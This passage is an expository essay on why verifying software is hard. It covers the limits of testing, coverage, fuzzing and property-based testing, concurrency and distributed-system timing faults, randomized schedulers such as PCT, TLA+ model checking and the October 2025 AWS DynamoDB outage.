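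An analyser is always enough to build a verifier with the same power. The verifier runs the analyser and checks whether the result implies the proposed assertion. If the set of assertions is finite and the verifier meets some mild conditions, the reverse is also possible. The analyser tries every assertion and returns the strongest one that the verifier confirms.

With infinitely many assertions, a verifier may have no analyser of equal power. Cousot and colleagues consider the assertions "the program stops on input 0 within n steps", for every whole number n, together with one assertion that is true of all programs. A verifier can check the claim for any given n by running the program for n steps. An analyser of equal power would have to return the exact number of steps if the program stops, and the assertion that is true of all programs if it doesn't. It would then solve the halting problem,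 so it can't exist.

Cousot and colleagues state this result for every infinite set of assertions, but their proof uses only this set, and the result fails for some others. One example is the set of assertions of the form "the program's text has at most n characters". For any program, an analyser can try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and return the first assertion that the verifier confirms. This search always ends if the verifier confirms at least one assertion for each program. So finding a true assertion is strictly harder than checking one for some infinite sets, but not all.

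The result still supports the belief that checking is easier. Anyone can confirm that a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long, but someone who has to find a limit never knows when to give up. Precise checking is possible here only because the assertions concern how long a run takes, which is not a semantic property. No method can confirm an assertion like "this program sorts every list" whenever it is true.

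### Real computers have finite memory

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with a fixed amount of memory and no new input can be in only finitely many states. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. Running it for as many steps as it has states therefore settles whether it stops, because a computer still running after that must have returned to an earlier state.

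The finite-memory objection is correct, and it removes the theoretical impossibility, but computers have far too many possible states to check by brute force. One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits, which gives 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. At a billion billion steps a second, running through them all would take more than 10²⁴⁴⁰ years. Ordinary laptops have millions of times as much memory, and each extra bit doubles the number of states.

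Programs are much shorter than lists of their states, and a better method might exploit this. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* shows how difficult that is in general, even for programs with only true-or-false variables and no loops. A few lines of such a program can encode the question of whether, for every value of a, there is a value of b such that for every value of c there is a value of d, and so on, that makes a formula true. Answering such questions is at least as hard as solving any problem in NP or coNP. Theorists expect every general method to take exponential time in the worst case, but have not proved it.

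Exhaustive checking works when a program has few enough states. Tools called model checkers explore these states automatically. According to the essay, model checking is probably the most common formal verification method in industry, partly because the programs that most need strict verification, such as those built into hardware, have usually been small.

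## Why passing tests does not show that bugs are absent

Most programs have too many states for a model checker to explore them all, so programmers mostly rely on tests. A failed test proves that the program has a bug, but software engineers have argued since the 1960s about what a passed test proves about the inputs nobody tried.

### Dijkstra's remark

At a 1969 software engineering conference in Rome, the computer scientist Alan Perlis argued that programmers don't need to prove their algorithms correct. According to NATO's report of the discussion, he thought that "a number of test cases properly studied will exhaust the testing problem". The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra replied, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

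Peter Lucas, of IBM's laboratory in Vienna, then described a proof that had revealed an error in how a compiler set aside memory. The compiler's developers and its product tests had both missed the error. When someone asked how often such obscure errors occur in practice, Lucas answered that nobody knows, and that this was the point.

Dijkstra repeated the remark in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970). The usual wording, that tests can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", comes from his *Notes on Structured Programming*, where it follows from an argument about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers.

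There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such numbers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Testing a sample could not establish this, because it might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that convincingly showing a mechanism to be correct requires studying how it works inside, not just its inputs and outputs.

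Computers have become much faster since then. At a billion tests a second, one machine could test every possible input to Dijkstra's multiplier in about seven months. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take the same machine about 585 years, or 10,000 such machines about three weeks. Adding a third 32-bit number multiplies the number of inputs by 4.3 billion, and the 10,000 machines would then take about 250 million years. Many programs accept documents or photographs, which contain far more data than three 32-bit numbers.

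Dijkstra also pointed out that a large program needs extremely reliable parts. If each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly pᴺ. A program with 1,000 parts that are each 99.9% likely to be correct has about a 37% chance of being correct.

### The inputs between the tests

Engineers in other fields also test only a few cases. If they measure how far a beam bends under one tonne and under two, they can be fairly sure how far it will bend under one and a half. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why this inference doesn't work for software. Parnas wrote it when he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for a planned defence against nuclear missiles.

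Parnas observes that continuous functions describe most traditional engineering products, so a small change in input causes only a small change in output. (Continuity alone doesn't limit how steeply the output can change, so the engineer also needs to know a limit on the steepness.) Software is not continuous, because a program can treat two neighboring inputs in completely different ways. The shop's discount program, for example, charges the right amount for totals of 9,999 and 10,001 cents and the wrong amount for 10,000.

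Computer hardware isn't continuous either, but it is usually more reliable than software. Parnas attributes this to repetition. Hardware designers build large circuits from many copies of small ones, which they can test exhaustively. The remaining design errors are usually in the parts that don't repeat. Programmers seldom have a good reason to write software this way, so they can't reduce their testing as hardware designers do.

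Because software lacks continuity, testers also can't rely on a safety margin. Engineers can load a bridge with more than it will ever carry, and if it holds, they can trust it with ordinary traffic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software usually has no such measure of stress. It fails on specific combinations of events, which need not be extreme.

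### Tests that run every line

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, which is the share of the program's text that the tests run. The shop's faulty program shows how little full coverage can guarantee. In the programming language Python it looks like this, where `//` divides and rounds down:

```
def amount_due(total):
    if total > 10000:
        return total - total // 10
    return total
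```

Tests with totals of 5,000 and 25,000 run every line, and the program passes both. Safety standards for the most critical aircraft software require stricter coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The shop's program has one decision with one condition, so the same two tests meet that requirement too, but they still miss the fault at 10,000.

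Coverage is even less help when the programmer has left something out. Suppose a one-line function divides the total price of an order by the number of items the customer kept. A test with a $120 order of five items, one of them returned, runs the whole function and gives the right answer of $30. The function still crashes if the customer returns everything, because it divides by zero. The programmer should have written a line to handle this case, but coverage measures only how much of the existing code the tests run.

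Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because tests provide no evidence about what a line does if they never run it.

### The binary-search fault

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. In his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley gave a version that he had proved correct and tested. Joshua Bloch wrote a similar program for Java's standard library. Bloch reports in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that both programs contained the same bug. In Java, the bug went unnoticed for about nine years, until it broke someone's program.

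The faulty line finds the middle of the remaining entries by adding the positions of the first and last ones and halving the sum. Java stores these positions as 32-bit numbers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If the sum is larger, it wraps around and becomes negative.

Suppose a list has 1.5 billion entries and the value being searched for is in the upper half. After the first comparison, the remaining positions run from 750,000,000 to 1,499,999,999. The program adds these two numbers to find the midpoint, but Java stores their sum, 2,249,999,999, as −2,044,967,297. Half of that is still negative, and lists have no negative positions, so the program stops with an error.

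The bug can appear only in lists of at least 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion. Bloch notes that such lists were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. Until then, tests on lists of realistic length could not reveal the bug. Bentley's proof did not reveal it either, because he assumed that the line computes an average, which is true for ordinary whole numbers but not always for numbers stored in 32 bits. According to NATO, a participant named Reynolds warned at the 1969 conference that obscure bugs become more likely to appear with time and wider use.

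The bug is easy to fix by adding half the distance between the two positions to the lower one. Bloch also proposed a fix for C and C++, but in 2008 Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that the C standard did not guarantee that it would work, and Bloch changed the fix. Bloch had already concluded that programmers should both prove and test their programs, and that even doing both won't eliminate bugs.

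### What a run of passed tests is worth

Many users don't need a program to be free of bugs, as long as it rarely fails. Tests can provide evidence of a low failure rate if testers choose inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in real use.

Suppose the program fails on a fraction p of such inputs. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the standard formula for the chance of at least one failure in n tests, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, the program passes 3,000 tests in a row only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees 3,000 straight passes can therefore rule out failure rates above 0.001 with 95% confidence.

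In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n passes is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, or about 0.05. The same rule applies to hours of operation if the chance of failure is the same in every hour:

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
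| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The last row is a familiar requirement in aviation: according to Littlewood and Strigini, civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

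Testing many copies of a system at once doesn't make it practical to detect very rare failures. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure with one copy, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Testers could instead fix each bug as it appears and estimate how quickly the program is improving. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, which leaves the rarely triggered ones for later. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large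 systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs may be difficult enough that different programmers make mistakes on them.

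Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. In their model, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). So after 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier evidence, not from the tests.

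The developers' track record doesn't add much evidence either. If a method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11-in-12 chance of succeeding in the next one, which is far below the confidence that an aircraft needs.

Slow systems can be an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the wait for a failure at the aviation rate falls to 1.3 years. They warn that this figure is optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, even though the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

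All these calculations assume that future use will resemble the tests. Butler and Finelli assume a constant chance of failure per input. Littlewood and Strigini require the test inputs to be statistically representative, and warn that a reliability figure from one environment can't be used to predict reliability in another. Java's binary search could have passed billions of tests on lists of ordinary length, and the 3/n bound would have been correct for people who searched such lists. But on a list of 1.5 billion entries, every search for a value in the upper half would have failed. The bound also doesn't hold against an attacker, who can look for a failing input and use it every time.

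### Knowing the right answer

A tester also needs a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether each output is right. The shop's program is easy to check, since anyone can take a tenth off a price. But people often write programs because they don't know the answers. If a program forecasts the weather or simulates a new aircraft wing, the tester may have nothing reliable to compare its output with.

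Even when an oracle exists, it can be slow. Butler and Finelli note that judging each answer often makes a test take much longer than running the program. The figure of 585 years for testing every input to a function of two 32-bit numbers assumes that an oracle can supply the right answer, or check the program's answer, a billion times a second.

A second program for the same task can serve as an oracle, but Knight and Leveson's results suggest that it may be wrong on the same inputs. An older version of the program helps detect changes, but it may contain the same bug. People can also write incorrect expected answers, which make correct programs fail. This has happened in benchmarks for AI-written code.

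Sometimes a tester can check an answer without already knowing it, as with the factors of a number. In other cases the tester can only check how answers relate to each other. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for 20 degrees as for 160. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even if they agree, since a program that always returns zero would pass.

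### When tests do prove correctness

Brucker (2016), in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, questions the use of Dijkstra's remark to treat proof as the holy grail and testing as a necessary evil. The remark is also too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a program has finitely many inputs, as with the shop's totals, testing them all proves it correct. A function of one 32-bit number has 4.3 billion inputs, which take about four seconds to test at a billion tests a second. Testing every input is a proof only if the output depends only on the input, which isn't true of programs with faults that depend on timing.

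Testers can sometimes prove correctness with far fewer tests if they know something about the program's structure. Suppose they have read the shop's program and know that it takes a tenth off every total above some threshold and leaves all others unchanged, but are unsure only of the threshold. If the program leaves 9,999 unchanged and discounts 10,000, the threshold lies between them, so these two tests prove that the program is correct for all 1,000,001 totals.

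In 1970, Dijkstra recommended that programmers use a program's structure to show that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Tony Hoare had made a similar suggestion at the 1969 conference, that tests could establish the starting cases of a mathematical proof and reasoning could cover the rest.

In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart set out general conditions under which passing a set of tests proves a program correct. The conditions apply to the rule used to choose the set. The rule is reliable if the program passes either all of the sets it allows or none of them. It is valid if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one of those sets reveals it. If the rule is both reliable and valid, and the program passes one set, it would pass them all. No set would then reveal a fault, and because the rule is valid, the program has none.

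The shop's faulty program shows why both conditions matter:

- *One total below 10,000 and one above it*: this rule is reliable, because the program passes every such pair. It is not valid, because no pair includes 10,000.
- *Any two totals*: this rule is valid, because some pairs include 10,000. It is not reliable, because the program passes most pairs and fails a few.

Goodenough and Gerhart's result is correct, but using it requires showing that a rule meets both conditions for the program being tested. For the pair 9,999 and 10,000, this required reading the program's text. In general, it can be as hard as proving the program correct directly.

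### Finding more bugs with the same effort

Most testers can't meet these conditions, so they look for tests that are more likely to expose faults. In property-based testing, the programmer states a property that should hold for every input, such as "the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input", and a tool generates inputs and checks whether the property holds for each one. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularized the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. When such a tool finds a failure, it usually tries to simplify the input, so the programmer might see a list of two numbers instead of fifty.

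The property partly solves the oracle problem, because nobody has to supply the right answer for each input. But inputs chosen evenly at random are unlikely to reveal a fault that affects very few of them. With 100 random totals, the chance of hitting the shop's one faulty total is about 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, a 95% chance would take about three million random tests, three times as many as testing every total once. Good tools therefore also try values that often cause trouble, such as zero, empty lists and numbers near a limit.

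Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes many small changes to the program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version. If the tests still pass, they may be too weak. For the corrected discount program, one such change would turn "at least 10,000" back into "more than 10,000". Tests with totals of 5,000 and 25,000 would still pass, even though they run every line, so the programmer would know to add a test at 10,000.

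A surviving change doesn't always mean that the tests are weak, because some changes make no difference to what the program computes. No algorithm can recognize all such changes, for much the same reason that no algorithm can recognize all sorting programs. A high score means only that the tests catch the tool's artificial faults, and real faults may be different. For example, the shop's owner wouldn't learn about gift cards from any of the usual small changes to the program.

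Fuzzing uses far more inputs and usually a much simpler oracle. A fuzzer automatically runs a program on generated inputs and checks for crashes, endless runs and illegal uses of memory. Purely random inputs rarely get far into a program. If a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes, only about one random file in 4.3 billion gets past that check.

Many fuzzers therefore use coverage as a guide. They make small changes to existing inputs and keep any result that reaches code earlier inputs didn't. If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, the fuzzer can keep each correct byte as it finds it and pass the check in a few thousand tries.

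Fuzzing has been very successful at finding bugs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed open-source software since 2016. By May 2025, according to Google, it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Many of these projects already had their own tests.

A long fuzzing run without a crash is harder to interpret. Fuzzers are designed to choose unusual inputs, so applying the 3/n rule to their results doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary users. They also miss any wrong answer that their oracle doesn't check for. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes could run the shop's program on every total and report nothing, because charging a customer 100 dollars instead of 90 doesn't make it crash.

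## Faults that depend on timing in concurrent and distributed systems

Testing every input proves a program correct only if the same input always leads to the same output. Programs that run several tasks at once often break this condition. The programmer sets the order of the steps within each task, but the operating system and hardware determine how steps from different tasks interleave, and this can change from run to run.

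### The lost update

Suppose the shop's website keeps a count of its orders. The website handles each customer in a separate thread, which is a sequence of steps that runs alongside others and shares memory with them. To count an order, a thread reads the counter, adds one, and writes the result back. The programmer may write this as a single line, but the computer carries it out in three steps. If the counter stands at 40 and two orders arrive together, the steps can happen in this order:

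| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 40 | | 40 |
| 2 | | reads 40 | 40 |
| 3 | adds one, giving 41 | | 40 |
| 4 | | adds one, giving 41 | 40 |
| 5 | writes 41 | | 41 |
| 6 | | writes 41 | 41 |

The shop has taken two orders and counted one. Programmers call this a lost update.

An interleaving is one possible sequence of the six steps. Each thread's steps stay in sequence, so there are 20 interleavings, one for each way to choose which three of the six positions belong to thread A. The total is right only if one thread writes before the other reads. Reading is a thread's first step and writing is its last, so this happens only in the two interleavings where one thread finishes before the other starts, and the other 18 lose an order.

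Two threads of n steps each can interleave in (2n)!/(n!)² ways, which is 184,756 for n = 10 and more than 10²⁹⁹ for n = 500.

A test can miss a fault that appears in 18 of 20 interleavings, because the interleavings are not equally likely. Suppose the three steps together take a billionth of a second, and each thread reaches them at a random moment within the same hundredth of a second. The two updates overlap in about one run in five million, so the test has about an 82% chance of passing a million times in a row. A server that ran such a pair of threads a thousand times a second would lose an order about every 83 minutes.

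Faults in real programs can be just as hard to find. In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues ran six programs with known timing faults a million times each under heavy load, and three of the faults never appeared.

A fault of this kind contributed to the blackout that cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada on 14 August 2003. At FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, two processes changed the same data at the same time, and the control room's alarm software got stuck in an endless loop. For more than an hour, while power lines were sagging into trees and failing, the operators didn't know that their alarms had stopped. The software's maker, GE Energy, later said that its customers had run it for over three million hours without triggering the fault. By the 3/n rule, that record rules out only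 failure rates above about one per million hours, and only if the timing in future use resembles the timing so far.

### Kinds of timing fault

A race condition is a fault that appears only when concurrent steps happen in certain orders. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) classifies such faults by the programmer's mistaken assumption. In an atomicity violation, the programmer assumed that a group of steps would run without interference, as with the shop's counter. In an example from the database MySQL, one thread checked that a piece of text existed and then printed it. If another thread deleted the text in between, the program crashed.

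An order violation occurs when two steps run in the opposite order from the one the programmer assumed. In the web browser Mozilla, one thread started a second thread and then stored a reference to it. If the second thread started running quickly enough, it used that reference before the first thread had stored it.

Programmers often prevent interference with locks. Only one thread can hold a lock at a time, and any other thread that needs it has to wait. If each thread takes the same lock before reading the counter and releases the lock after writing, the shop loses no orders. But locks can cause deadlock, in which threads wait for each other in a circle. If thread A holds lock 1 and is waiting for lock 2, while thread B holds lock 2 and is waiting for lock 1, neither can ever continue.

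Many tools look for data races, in which two threads use the same variable without a common lock or similar protection, and at least one of them changes it. Some data races are harmless, and a program with no data races can still have a race condition. Suppose each of the shop's threads takes the lock to read the counter, releases it, adds one, and takes the lock again to write the result. The lock protects every use of the counter, so there is no data race, but the order in the table can still occur.

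### When the steps run on different machines

A distributed system is a group of computers that work together by sending messages. Their steps interleave as those of threads do, and the network can also lose messages, delay them, or deliver them in the wrong order. One machine can fail while the rest keep running, which engineers call partial failure. The others can't distinguish a machine that has crashed from one that is slow or cut off.

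Suppose the shop's server sends a payment company a request to charge a customer and gets no reply. The customer has paid if the network lost the reply, but not if it lost the request. The server may charge her twice if it retries, or send the goods for free if it gives up. The usual remedy is to number each request so that the payment company can recognize a repeat, but a programmer who tests only on a reliable network may never notice the problem.

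Clocks on different machines also show different times. When two copies of a record conflict, many systems keep the one with the later timestamp. Suppose a customer enters her address through one machine and corrects it two seconds later through another, whose clock is five seconds slow. The correction gets the earlier timestamp, and the system keeps the wrong address.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes a case of partial failure in HBase, a distributed database. A network error cut off one server, so the master machine treated it as failed and began to recover its data from its log. But the server came back, started a new log, and accepted new data from users. The master had read only the old log, so when it gave the recovered data to a replacement server, the database lost the new data.

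### How many threads and steps a fault needs

Most of the timing faults that researchers have studied are fairly simple, although concurrent programs can have far too many possible interleavings to test them all. Lu and colleagues examined 105 concurrency bugs in MySQL, Mozilla, the web server Apache and the office suite OpenOffice. Of these, 101 needed at most two threads, even though servers can run hundreds. For 97 of the bugs, a particular order among at most four operations guaranteed the failure, whatever the order of everything else. The operations were uses of memory or, for deadlocks, taking and releasing resources such as locks.

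Checking groups of four operations instead of every full interleaving makes the search much smaller. Two threads that each use shared memory 500 times have more than 10²⁹⁹ interleavings but only about 41 billion groups of four operations, and a single run covers many groups at once.

Failures in distributed systems show a similar pattern. Yuan and colleagues studied 198 failures that users had reported in five widely used data systems. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of them, and 90% needed at most three input events, such as starting a service or writing a file. Of the failures that needed more than one event, 88% depended on the order of the events.

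Of these failures, 74% were certain to occur once the right events happened in the right order, regardless of finer timing. Of the 51 others, 27 depended on whether an input event came before or after some step inside the system, an order that a tester can partly control. Another 20 came from interactions between threads and were much harder to reproduce.

Yuan and colleagues also examined the 48 failures that affected all or most users. In 92% of these, the software detected a non-fatal error but handled it incorrectly. In one case, the error-handling code did little more than record the error, beside a programmer's "TODO" note, and the failure took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. The researchers concluded that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58% of these failures.

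*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin et al., 2026) found that 197 of 200 kernel bugs needed at most two threads. But that thread count excludes interrupt handlers, the short routines that the processor runs as soon as a device needs attention. Fifty-five of the bugs required an interrupt handler to run at a particular moment. Automatic testing is also difficult because 90 of the bugs depended on hardware missing from the virtual machines used by Syzbot, the kernel's leading automatic testing service. Concurrency bugs stayed in the kernel for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 days for kernel bugs in general.

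A tool that tried every interleaving of the program's steps would miss one of these bugs, because no interleaving produces it. Each processor marks itself as done and then checks whether all of them are, so that the last to finish can reset a timer. With two processors, whichever marks itself second should see both marks. But on PowerPC chips, a processor can check the other's mark before its own has become visible to the other. Each may then find the other unmarked, in which case neither resets the timer.

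All three studies cover bugs that someone had already found and, in most cases, fixed. Lu and colleagues also chose reports that explained the cause clearly. A bug that needs five threads and a dozen steps in a rare order is less likely to be found, fixed and clearly explained, so the true share of simple bugs is probably lower than in these studies.

### Taking control of the schedule

Timing makes it harder even to demonstrate that a bug exists. For an ordinary program, a failing input is a certificate that anyone can check. To fail, a concurrent program may also need the right interleaving, and people who see a failure seldom know which one occurred. According to Gong and colleagues, only 7.5% of the kernel bugs came with a way to reproduce them. Yuan and colleagues note that adding a single line of logging can make a failure disappear.

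A testing tool can avoid this problem by choosing the interleaving itself. Musuvathi, the architect of Microsoft's CHESS tool, explains in *The CHESS scheduler* how it takes complete control of a program's threads away from Windows. CHESS can then run the same test repeatedly, with a different interleaving each time.

CHESS tries the interleavings with the fewest preemptions first. A preemption is a point where the scheduler interrupts a thread that could have continued. The lost update needs only one, because CHESS can stop thread A after it reads the counter, let B finish, and then resume A. Two threads of 500 steps that never have to wait for each other have 998 interleavings with one preemption and about half a million with two. CHESS can work through these but could still miss a fault that needs three preemptions. The number of these interleavings also rises steeply with the number of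 threads.

Another approach is to choose interleavings at random, though flipping a coin at every step works badly. If a fault appears only when one thread completes 50 steps before the other starts, the coin has to land the same way 50 times in a row, which has a chance of about one in 10¹⁵. Burckhardt and colleagues designed a method called probabilistic concurrency testing, or PCT, that makes far fewer random choices:

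1. Give the threads random priorities, and always run the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something.
2. Pick d − 1 random steps in the run. When a thread reaches one of them, move it below all the threads that still have their original priorities.

Here d is the depth of the faults the tester wants to find. A fault's depth is the smallest number of conditions of the form "this step comes before that one" that guarantee the fault occurs. The lost update has depth 2, because A must read before B writes, and B must read before A writes.

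If a program has at most n threads and takes at most k steps in total, each run of PCT finds any given fault of depth d with probability at least 1/(n × kᵈ⁻¹). A fault of depth 1 occurs if one particular thread falls behind all the others, and PCT gives that thread the lowest priority with probability 1/n. Each additional level of depth may require a switch at one particular step out of k, which multiplies the probability by 1/k.

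For the lost update, n is 2 and k is 6, so the guaranteed minimum chance of finding the fault in one run is 1 in 12. The actual chance is 1 in 3, because the switch can come either after the first thread reads or after it adds, and either thread can go first. For two threads with 1,000 steps in total, the guaranteed minimum for a fault of depth 2 is 1 in 2,000, so about 6,000 runs give a 95% chance of finding any given fault of that depth. A fault of depth 3 takes about 6 million runs for the same chance.

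PCT found all six known faults, including the three that never appeared in a million ordinary runs. One of these three appeared in 70% of PCT's runs, although the guaranteed rate was only about 1 in 10,000. Burckhardt and colleagues could compare PCT with CHESS on two of the faults. CHESS needed about 200 runs to find one and 1,000 to find the other, while PCT needed 6 and 35. *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) presents a method with similar guarantees for distributed systems.

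PCT's guarantee is more useful than a count of passed tests because it quantifies the chance of missing a fault of a given depth. But it holds only for the input the tester supplies. Burckhardt and colleagues regard finding inputs that trigger concurrency bugs as a separate, unsolved problem. The tester also needs an oracle to recognize a wrong result.

### Simulating failures and causing real ones

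Deterministic simulation extends this control to a whole distributed system. Developers run every machine's code inside one program, which also simulates the network, the disks and the clocks. The program uses a random number generator to decide which messages to delay and which machines to crash. Starting the generator from the same number, called a seed, repeats the run exactly, so a seed that leads to a failure works as a certificate of that failure. The simulated clock can also skip idle periods, so the program can cover hours of operation in much less time.

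The developers of FoundationDB, a distributed database, popularized this method. They designed the database for simulation from the beginning, whereas existing software often reads the clock or starts threads in ways a simulator can't control. A simulator also produces only the kinds of failure its developers thought of, and real disks and networks may fail in other ways.

Jepsen, which the engineer Kyle Kingsbury began in 2013, tests real databases on real machines by sending them requests while it cuts network connections, pauses programs and changes clocks. It then compares the record of requests and replies with what the database's makers promise. One common promise is that the database behaves as if it handled requests one at a time, each at some moment between the request and its reply. If a customer saves a new address, gets confirmation and then sees the old address, no such order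 is consistent with the record. Jepsen has found violations of this kind in many well-known databases.

Checking the record can take exponential time with the known methods, because the checker must find an order of the requests that explains all the replies, or show that none exists. Such an order is a certificate that the record is consistent with the promise, and anyone can check it quickly once it is found. To avoid a long search, testers keep the records short or design the requests so that violations are easy to spot. Jepsen also doesn't control the interleaving of steps within each machine, so repeating a test may not reproduce the failure.

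### Checking the design

Engineers can look for timing faults before they write any code. They describe a design in TLA+, a language created by Leslie Lamport, as a set of states and the steps between them. A model checker then explores every state that a small version of the system can reach, including those that follow crashes and lost messages. If a state breaks a requirement, such as "the system never loses confirmed data", the checker lists the steps that led to it.

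Amazon's engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. In 2015, Chris Newcombe and his colleagues there reported that it had exposed a fault in how DynamoDB, one of the company's databases, was designed to copy data between machines. The fault could lose data, and the shortest way to trigger it took 35 steps. Engineers had not found it through design reviews, code reviews or extensive testing. Few testers would have found it by trying short sequences of events, so the studies of reported bugs don't justify searching only for simple ones.

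Even if the design is correct, the code may not follow it. Programmers usually translate the design into code by hand, and may later change the code without updating the model. The model also leaves out details such as how the code handles a full disk. Researchers have found bugs even in distributed systems whose code came with a machine-checked proof.

Translating a design into code can easily introduce timing faults, because one step in the model may become several in the code. Suppose a design includes the step "if this plan is newer than the current one, install it". The model checker treats the comparison and the installation as a single step, so nothing can happen between them. If the code first compares the plans and installs the new one later, another machine may install an even newer plan in the meantime. The code then replaces that plan with an older one, which the design doesn't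 allow.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A fault of this form set off a major outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other organizations. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that manages DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates the names of online services into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach them.

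A large and changing set of machines distributes DynamoDB's traffic. A program called the DNS Planner regularly plans which machines should receive traffic and how much. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, carry out the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that if one fails, the others can continue.

Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates DynamoDB's DNS names one by one. Each update is a transaction, so it takes effect completely or not at all, and two Enactors can't leave a name with a mixture of two plans. But the check isn't part of any of these transactions.

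Shortly before midnight on 19 October, Pacific time, the Enactors' steps fell into a harmful order:

1. One Enactor checked its plan and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
2. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans to every name and started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
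3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the Northern Virginia region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, so it didn't prevent this.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

This removed every address for the region's main DynamoDB name, so no new connections through that name could succeed. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented all the Enactors from applying further plans, so people had to repair the records by hand.

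The fault is an atomicity violation, like the lost update, because another program can act between the check and the change that relies on it. It also fits the pattern in the bug studies, since it involved only two Enactors and a few steps. It was rare because one Enactor had to fall many plans behind and then reach the main name just as the other was cleaning up. Repeating the check inside each transaction would have stopped the old plan from replacing the newer one.

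The DynamoDB failure began at 11:48 p.m. Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but some other services took much longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, uses DynamoDB to check on the physical servers that host them. A management program holds a lease on each server and must renew it every few minutes. During the outage the renewals failed, so leases gradually ran out, and EC2 can't start new virtual machines on a server without a lease.

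When DynamoDB recovered, the management program tried to renew the leases on a very large number of servers at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting the management machines, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

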